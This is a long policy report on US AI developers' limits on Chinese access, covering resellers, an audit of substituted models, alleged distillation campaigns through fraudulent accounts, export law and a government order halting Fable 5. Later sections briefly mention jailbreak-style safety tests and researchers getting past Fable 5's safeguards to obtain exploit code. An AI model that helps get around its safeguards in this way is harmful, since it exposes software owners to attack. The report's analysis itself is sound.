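Chinese citizens abroad are likely to be wrongly flagged more often than other customers, even if no developer sets out to exclude them. They are more likely to have a Chinese phone number or bank card, to visit family in China and to leave a laptop set to Chinese time. An average error rate can hide this difference. If 200,000 of the legitimate accounts in the example belonged to Chinese citizens abroad and they received a quarter of the wrong flags, the detector would flag about one in eight of them, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the other legitimate customers. A developer could look for such a gap by comparing how often appeals succeed for different groups, but it would need to know its customers' nationality,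 which most customers have never had to reveal.

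## How much use from China continues?

Many people in China still use American models, including engineers at some of the country's largest technology companies. Nobody outside the developers knows how many, and the developers probably don't either. Whether this means the limits have failed depends on their purpose.

### What would count as success?

The strictest standard is no access at all, which a developer would need to meet if a single user could do great harm, for example by using a model to break into a power grid. Anthropic doesn't say it has met this standard. When it announced its ownership rule in September 2025, it acknowledged that companies from restricted regions were still using its services. A year later, it told investors that its compliance measures had not always worked, according to Zhou's summary of the share prospectus.

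A developer could also aim only to reduce access. If the purpose is to slow the spread of AI through China's economy, keeping out half of the companies that would otherwise use Claude would help. To judge the effect, someone would have to estimate how many companies would use Claude without the limits.

Access could also become more expensive, more time-consuming and less reliable. A programmer whose account closes every few weeks, or who gets a weaker model than the one she paid for, still has access but benefits less from it.

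Finally, a developer could aim for traceable access, so that it knows who its customers are and can stop those who misuse the model. OpenAI gave a similar reason for serving some Chinese-owned companies in Singapore.

These aims can conflict. Suppose 100,000 people in China use a model openly, and a new limit makes 70,000 of them stop while the other 30,000 keep using it but hide their location. Use has fallen by 70 percent, but the developer can no longer trace any of its users in China. If the developer is mostly concerned that its model helps China's economy, the limit has worked well. If it is concerned about a few dangerous users, it may be worse off, because those users have the strongest reason to keep using the model and hide.

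### Why is there no reliable count?

A developer can close the accounts of users it identifies in China, so those who remain are mostly users it hasn't identified. It can count the accounts it bans, but a rise in bans may mean more rule-breaking or better detection. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people, since one person may open hundreds of accounts or share one with hundreds of others.

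Revenue is also a poor guide to how much use continues. Anthropic's estimate of the ownership rule's cost in revenue covers business the company knew it would lose. It leaves out customers who had concealed their location or owners and kept paying.

Surveys of Chinese companies, by contrast, can undercount use of Claude Code. The research firm IDC credits Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool, with 47.6 percent of China's market for AI coding tools. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), could not find IDC's method but guessed that it relied on company surveys. Such surveys would record the tool a company provides, even if its programmers use Claude Code instead.

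The remaining evidence consists of impressions, which mostly agree. Ding quotes Afra Wang, a writer who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026. She found none who used Chinese coding tools. They used American ones and mentioned Claude more than any other model, although Anthropic has the strictest rule. Wang warned of confirmation bias, and AI developers in two rich cities are hardly typical of Chinese programmers. In April, Juro Osawa wrote in The Information that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses got around its restrictions. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried also described Claude Code as popular with programmers in China.

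These accounts are good evidence that use is common among people who build software with AI, but they can't show whether the number of users is closer to a hundred thousand or several million.

### The CISPA audit

The most careful measurement so far is of researchers' use of unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched published research for traces of these resellers, then tested what three of them supplied. Most of the team works at CISPA, a German research center for information security.

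The sample came from papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR on machine learning and ACL on language processing. Of these papers, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those used language models through an API. The code in 21 of the 92 (23 percent) sent requests to at least one unofficial reseller.

The team then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for other projects that used the same resellers. Those projects led to more resellers, and the team repeated the search until it found no new ones. In total, it found 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where developers restrict access.

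The 187 papers show that the practice is widespread, but they don't give a rate, because the search looked only for papers that used resellers. The figure of 21 out of 92 does give a rate, but from a small group.

The researchers tested three of the more popular resellers and eight models: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That gave them 24 endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests for a particular model. They bought access to each endpoint and compared it with the developer's own service between September and December 2025.

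To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers asked it a set of questions and found which known model gave the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did. The researchers also tested the method on endpoints they had built themselves, where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3 percent of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 24 on average.

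A failed check did not always mean that the buyer got something worse. The table separates the American models from the Chinese ones.

| Models on sale | Endpoints tested | Matched the model on sale | Matched another model from the same developer | Matched another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 18 endpoints sold as American models, 15 matched some model from the advertised company. Two sold as GPT-5 matched a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched a small Qwen model from Alibaba. If the 15 matches are correct, the three resellers were still supplying American models in late 2025, more than a year after OpenAI began its stricter blocking.

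Models that passed the identity check could also perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37 percent of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's own service. On a question about a woman in labor with heavy bleeding who asks to move to another hospital, the official model chose the right answer in all three attempts, while the resellers' versions all chose the same wrong answer every time. On legal questions, the resellers' versions were 40 to 43 percentage points less accurate than the official model.

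Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money. The three results were almost identical, which points to a common cause, but the researchers could not establish it from outside.

The other results were mixed. On mathematics and science questions, one reseller's models scored an average of only 2.64 percentage points below the official services, while another's scored 9.81 points below. Across all the tests, which also covered how steady response times were, only 4 of the 24 endpoints raised no warning. Anyone who depended on these resellers therefore couldn't be sure of the quality of their access or that it would last. By the time the team wrote up its results, 4 of the 17 resellers had closed.

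### What the audit leaves unknown about China

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 92 projects, or of the 21 that used resellers, came from China. If 40 of the 92 were Chinese, the share of Chinese projects that used a reseller would be more than half if they accounted for all 21, but only a quarter if they accounted for 10. Researchers elsewhere also have reasons to use resellers, including cost and trouble with payment.

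Academic use is also unusually easy to observe because researchers, unlike banks or carmakers, often publish their code, which shows where it sends requests. The count misses researchers who kept their code private or used a chatbot through its website. The two conferences chose the papers before OpenAI's block of July 2024, so the count can't show whether that block or Anthropic's later ownership rule reduced use.

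The audit did not test Claude. Its findings on quality cover three resellers over four months, and the researchers don't extend them to the other 14.

### Ant and ByteDance

The best evidence on large companies is a Financial Times report of 2 July 2026, which relied on five ByteDance employees and on people familiar with the matter. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that Ant gave staff corporate Claude accounts, and that ByteDance did not arrange access but began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions during 2026.

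ByteDance therefore started paying for Claude after Anthropic barred all Chinese-controlled companies. Like Ant, it develops its own AI models, and it presumably would not have paid for a competitor's if its engineers had found its own just as good. However, five employees can establish that the scheme existed, but not how many of their colleagues used it.

The practices broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic could close the accounts, but neither company faced a legal penalty for opening or funding them.

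Anthropic responded by repeating that it prohibits using Claude in China and helping others to do so. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic also called itself the only frontier developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI's and Google's sales in Singapore support this claim, but having the strictest rule does not necessarily mean having the fewest Chinese users. The Free Press Journal's summary includes neither a denial of the findings about Ant and ByteDance nor a figure for how many accounts were closed.

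Ant should have been one of the easier cases for Anthropic to detect, since the customer was a famous company whose owners are publicly known. ByteDance's engineers were harder to find because they used personal subscriptions, which don't show where the subscriber works.

Some companies do follow the restrictions. Goldman Sachs stopped its Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic's models in April 2026, and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June, both after reading Anthropic's terms strictly, according to Lo. Both banks are American and have compliance departments and a contract to protect. The limit clearly reduced their bankers' access, but most of those affected were unlikely to be people Anthropic was worried about.

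### What developers can no longer see

If a customer uses her own account to ask a model for help with a weapon one week and with a disguised shipment the next, the developer can connect the requests to each other and to her name. If she uses an unofficial reseller, her requests arrive under the reseller's credentials, mixed with those of its other customers. The developer still sees the text and can refuse a dangerous request, but it may not be able to tell who sent it or what else that person asked.

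Resellers also make the developer's response less precise. Closing a reseller's account cuts off students and translators along with the person the developer was looking for, and all of them can move to another reseller. If the reseller has secretly substituted a different model, the developer never sees the request.

A developer that opened its service to China might still miss some threats. A state hacking group would probably hide its identity anyway, as the group that misused Claude Code reportedly did. The limits mainly reduce what a developer can see of ordinary use in China, which would help it recognize unusual behavior. This is a plausible drawback, but no developer has published figures showing how much it matters.

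### Research on the wrong model

The damage to research is better documented, because Zhang and colleagues repeated a common kind of safety test. They sent harmful requests in forms designed to get past a model's safeguards, and another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). With one of these forms, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's service and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who relied on a reseller would have reported that the model was safer than it was.

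The errors went in both directions. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI. Both scores are very low, but a paper that gave only the ratio could report that the attack worked twice as well as it did on the real model.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that if experiments in 30 percent of the 187 papers had to be repeated, the cost would be $115,000 to $140,000, including researchers' time, which is small for a whole field. Identifying those papers would be harder. A reseller may have supplied the right model one month and a substitute the next, and without a record of which model produced each response, an author may be unable to tell whether a result is sound. The team withheld the papers' titles and did not accuse anyone of misconduct, partly because no norm at the time required authors to check.

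Developers could reduce this drawback without opening their services to everyone in China. Zhang and colleagues propose sponsored access for researchers, and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the tests. These collaborations need no change to a location rule, although a contract might still forbid them if the co-author were in effect providing access to people in China.

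### Do the limits push people towards Chinese models?

Alibaba made the clearest push for a Chinese alternative when it banned Claude Code over the hidden tracking code and directed its programmers to its own coding tool, Qoder. Ding translated a popular post from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, on why such bans might matter. According to the post, programmers at big Chinese companies rarely used their employers' coding tools, and those tools would improve once a ban brought them more users and feedback.

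The post also predicted that every major Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. That did not happen, and Ding called the post overblown. A reader replied to ChinAI that Alibaba employees had told him Claude Code was more convenient at work than the alternatives and that its model was better than what Qoder gave them. This account is secondhand, but it fits what Wang heard in January.

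In a contrary example from Osawa's report, the founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code in April 2026, just after Anthropic introduced its identity checks, though he did not know whether they were the reason. Losing access led him to switch to Codex, a coding tool from Anthropic's American competitor OpenAI, which did not ask for identity documents.

Lo expects most foreigners who lose American models to switch to Chinese ones that are good enough and much cheaper. Figures from OpenRouter, a platform where customers can use many companies' models, seem at first to support him. At the start of 2026, Chinese models processed less than half as many tokens there as American ones, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. In the last week of June, they processed 25 trillion tokens, 78 percent more than American models.

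The US government directive that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models may not explain the surge, although both came in the same month and the headline connects them. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times between February and the directive, and OpenRouter emphasized the Chinese models' low cost. Even if the directive did cause the surge, it was a government order, so the surge would be little evidence of the effect of company limits. The figures also don't measure demand inside China, where customers can buy directly from Chinese developers.

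Limits that differ between companies probably push fewer users toward Chinese models, because a user Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI. If every American developer checked identities as Anthropic does, the Beijing founder might have chosen a Chinese tool. The quality of the Chinese alternatives matters at least as much. Wang met her developers six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivaled the best American ones. A programmer who loses Claude now gives up less by switching to a Chinese model than those developers would have.

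## Have the limits stopped Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs?

The limits have not stopped Chinese developers from training on American models' outputs. American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers have kept collecting answers from models whose terms forbid it. The largest campaign with published figures began more than seven months after Anthropic introduced its ownership rule. It is far less clear how much those answers improved the Chinese models, and the case for stricter limits depends heavily on that.

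### Why a few customers matter

If a limit keeps out nine of every ten Chinese companies that want Claude for bookkeeping, China loses roughly nine-tenths of the benefit of that use. Distillation is different because a single developer that collects enough of Claude's answers can train its own model on them and publish the weights. Every company that Anthropic turned away can then download that model and get some of Claude's capabilities.

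A developer may not need many answers from an American model to train its own. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, a number a busy office could request from a chatbot in a week. They had a second OpenAI model translate the answers and ended up with 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

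A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to an expensive question. The American model answers it once, and the Chinese team trains on the saved answer. A developer can also have the stronger model write practice problems for the weaker one or grade its attempts.

### The accusations

OpenAI told American lawmakers in February 2026 that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Defense One (2026) quoted a letter to the House committee on China in which OpenAI reported signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models".

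On 23 February, Anthropic published the first detailed figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, had just over 150,000, or less than 1 percent. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Users of those accounts sometimes asked Claude to rewrite answers about dissidents and party leaders so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

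The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported that he accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. He named no companies and gave no count of exchanges. The practical commitments were modest. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) lists wider information sharing among American developers, help with detection, and joint work on curbing the abuse.

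Anthropic next accused a much bigger company, Alibaba, in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the operators concentrated on software engineering and on multi-step tasks that the model does by itself.

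OpenAI's suspension of users linked to Alibaba became public on 10 July. Sina's *OpenAI 突然封了中国某大厂的海外账户* (2026), a Chinese article on the Financial Times report, describes OpenAI closing several batches of overseas accounts. It does not give the number of accounts or exchanges, which a comparison with Anthropic's case would require.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Three weeks later, OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation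 (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

### What the Chinese side replied

The companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter, and none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier denied part of the charge. Its researchers told reviewers of their R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but they acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers those models had written.

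Chinese officials have been more vocal. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". After the advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports. She added that China's progress came from "self-reliance and strength in science and technology", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

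The commerce ministry gave the fullest answer, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. Although the ministry called the accusations groundless, it mostly defended the practice and did not specifically deny that the six companies had distilled Claude and GPT.

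The charge of double standards is partly fair. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) found American developers building on Chinese models in a series of product launches that summer. But the Chinese developers had published those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about people who opened accounts under false identities to use a model it had refused to sell them.

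Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some collecting of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official familiar with the exchange told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against actual theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

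### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from the accusers, and they have published little of it. The September advisory is the most specific document and so the easiest to check, but part of it conflicts with the timeline of events.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out after that. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, which could account for some of the eight. But GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, too late for the period the agencies give. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the details that outsiders cannot check, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

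A different problem with the list for Moonshot is that it includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could download and train on without opening an account or getting around any restriction.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Many press reports treated that figure as the cost of the whole project, but DeepSeek's technical report had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

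The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that the government could have been aware of the campaigns without directing them. The documents Reuters reviewed are consistent with this, since they show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but not instructing companies to distill American models.

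Anthropic's figures for Alibaba don't show how much of the traffic was distillation. Spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which is what a programmer might send in an ordinary morning. That would explain why the campaign was hard to spot one account at a time, but it also means that some of the traffic may have come from engineers who wanted help with their code. Alibaba's staff were evidently using Claude Code, since the company banned it in July, and the three agencies say that MiniMax used the same tool for its own software development as well as for distillation.

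Resellers make the count even harder to interpret. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic can read the requests and may have separated the two kinds, but Reuters' account of the June letter includes no breakdown.

Anthropic had reasons both to report the copying of its models and to keep quiet about it. In its February post, it argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed, when much of the progress came from American models. Anthropic lobbies for chip controls, so it has a reason to believe this. But it was also preparing to sell shares. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, said in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the affair could make the company look strategically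 important, but that worries about its future profits would probably weigh more with investors. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to have invented a campaign that made its product look easy to copy.

### How large is large enough?

The number of exchanges is not enough to judge how much they helped a developer, because that also depends on how the developer used them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba case contained 1,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic gave no token count), they would total 28.8 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of V3's training text. Used only as general training text for a new model, they would add very little.

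But developers mostly use distilled answers in the later stages of training, when a model that has already been trained on most of the internet learns to reason, write software or follow instructions. These stages need far less data. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek made smaller Qwen and Llama models much better at mathematics and programming by training them on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model. The table compares Anthropic's figures with that number.

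| Accused developer | Reported exchanges with Claude | Compared with 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About a fifth |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 times |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 36 times |

These figures are upper limits, because developers throw away poor answers and some exchanges were probably never meant for training. But if even a tenth of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba became training examples, that would be more than three times as many as DeepSeek needed. The MiniMax and Alibaba campaigns were therefore large enough to matter. DeepSeek's may not have been, judging by volume alone, but it reportedly used Claude partly to grade answers, and 150,000 good grades could be more useful than 150,000 ordinary replies.

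The campaigns were large enough to have improved the Chinese developers' models, but their size doesn't show whether they did. The best test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the American models' answers and one without, and compare them. The Chinese developers could do this but have no reason to publish the result. An American developer could come fairly close by training an open-weight Qwen model on a similar set of Claude's answers. Neither Anthropic's February report nor the September advisory included such a test. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of how the six companies build models, but the companies could have spent heavily on campaigns that helped only a little.

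MiniMax's behavior is better evidence that the answers were valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. A developer that could get the same results from its own model, or from an older one, would have had little reason to do this.

### Does distillation explain China's progress?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own answer.

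The documents don't settle whether the limits have worked, but they show how ordinary training on American models' outputs has become. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported using GPT-4o, by then nearly two years old, to write plans for teams of AI agents. They then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such work. Chinese developers don't need the latest American model to teach narrow skills like these, so a limit that protected only the newest models would not have prevented either project.

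Kratsios conceded that the copies, although cheaper, do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He also argued that the copies' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers had similarly warned in 2024 that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

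If Kratsios is right, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as detection improved. Anthropic described new detection systems in February 2026 and began checking identities in April, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Either Moonshot kept getting what it needed from American models, as the agencies allege, or it needed less than US officials think. Both explanations weaken the case that company limits can preserve much of a lead.

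The "main reason" claim seems too strong for the public evidence. A developer that trains on another model's answers still needs a capable model to start from, and the chips and skilled people to train it. But "one factor" could mean anything from 5 percent of the improvement to half of it, and saving six months would matter a great deal if American companies were only a year ahead.

Anthropic and the White House also say that distillation removes a model's safeguards. This is plausible but incomplete, because a model trained on another model's refusals can learn to refuse dangerous requests too. Whether it does depends mostly on which training examples its developer chooses, and a Chinese developer would face the same choice if it wrote every example itself.

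### A rule about owners or a rule about copying?

Anthropic refused to serve Alibaba anywhere in the world, while OpenAI sold to Alibaba's Singapore unit and watched for misuse. Both companies say they then caught users linked to Alibaba extracting answers, so neither policy prevented the attempts. The comparison is rough and can't show which policy let users extract more, because it is not public whether the accounts OpenAI closed were connected to the Singapore unit.

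The ownership rule helps against distillation because it lets Anthropic turn away a known Chinese lab before sending it any answers. Labs that want to copy Claude must therefore pay resellers and keep replacing closed accounts, which sometimes gets them caught. The rule has much less effect on a lab that is willing to pay.

Distillation alone does not justify refusing every Chinese-owned company. All six companies in the advisory develop AI models, so Anthropic could cover them by refusing any company that trains competing models, along with its affiliates. A Chinese-owned hotel chain in Paris could still use Anthropic's models under that rule. To justify refusing the hotel chain too, Anthropic has to rely on its arguments about Chinese law and military use.

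The narrower rule would be difficult to apply to companies like Meituan. Most people would not call a food-delivery company an AI developer, but Meituan's researchers trained a model with GPT-4o's help. As more ordinary companies adapt models for their own use, a developer would have to ask each customer what it trains, and some would lie. Under a broad ownership rule, the developer does not have to ask Chinese companies this, but it also refuses many that train nothing.

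Enforcing a ban on copying also requires better detection than developers have had so far. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that the leading companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success", and that they had to balance preventing misuse against keeping access easy (Toner, 2026). The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Customers can appeal if their account is closed, but The Next Web objects that those wrongly suspected under this approach would get worse answers and have no way to know.

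Proposals in Washington so far target the extraction of models more than Chinese ownership. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would require the government to list those responsible for extracting models and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert distillation by Chinese companies crossed into theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Neither approach would affect the Chinese-owned hotel chain, but the government would need stronger evidence than the advisory's list of models to show which company was behind the accounts.

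## Can company limits take the place of government controls?

One company's limit can't achieve what a law binding every American developer could, because a customer that one company refuses can buy from another. Still, company limits have had to substitute for such a law, because as of December 2026, US law leaves developers to decide most questions about selling model access to Chinese-owned companies. When the government intervened in June 2026, its order applied to only one developer and treated British customers the same as Chinese ones.

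### What the law covers now

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, has long held that letting someone abroad use a computer or program over the internet is not an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS has used similar reasoning to conclude that foreigners can use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. A chatbot fits this description well, since a user abroad receives text while the model stays on an American server.

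This is why OpenAI and Google could lawfully supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on the 1260H list, but that list restricts only the Pentagon's purchases. Other laws do forbid some sales. For example, an American developer may not deal with a company on the Treasury's main sanctions list or knowingly support Chinese military intelligence, even if it exports nothing.

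US rules are much stricter for chips than for access to models. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. Alibaba's Singapore unit therefore can't buy Nvidia's best chips without the US government's permission, but it can pay to use a model that runs on them.

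The government came closest to a general control on models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created a worldwide licensing system for chips and a new control on model weights. The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted published weights. A developer would have needed a license to send a copy of such a model to a company in Shanghai, which developers of closed models did not want to do anyway. The rule did not require a license to let that company use the model remotely.

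In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can still restrict a particular model, as it showed in June.

### The bills and the November rule

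The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in April 2025, is the bill that would change the most. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick announced a Senate version in December 2025 (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed Lawler's bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). In mid-November 2026, the Associated Press reported that it had still passed only the House (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

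The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located somewhere else. It covers only use that the commerce secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses for that access and punish violations. Lawler has argued for the bill mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, but an "item" in export law can also be software or technology, so the power would probably extend to hosted models. The definition also includes negligent access, which could matter to a developer that failed to check who its customers were.

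However, the bill would only give BIS the power to restrict access. Even if the Senate passed it, OpenAI could keep selling to Alibaba's Singapore unit until BIS wrote a rule against such sales.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a later, milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

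BIS acted on rented chips without waiting for either bill. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a seller to get a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries. The threshold is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score a little under 16,000 each. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

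Wiley notes that the rule narrows BIS's old view of remote access but does not abandon it. BIS (2026) presented it as a rule about chips and servers and did not mention access to finished models. The rule controls chips that companies send abroad or transfer there, so a model served from a data center in Virginia seems to fall outside it. A foreign data center that ran an American model mainly for one large Chinese customer would be a harder case.

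### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

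The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who ordered it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited powers to control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

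The order covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

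Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

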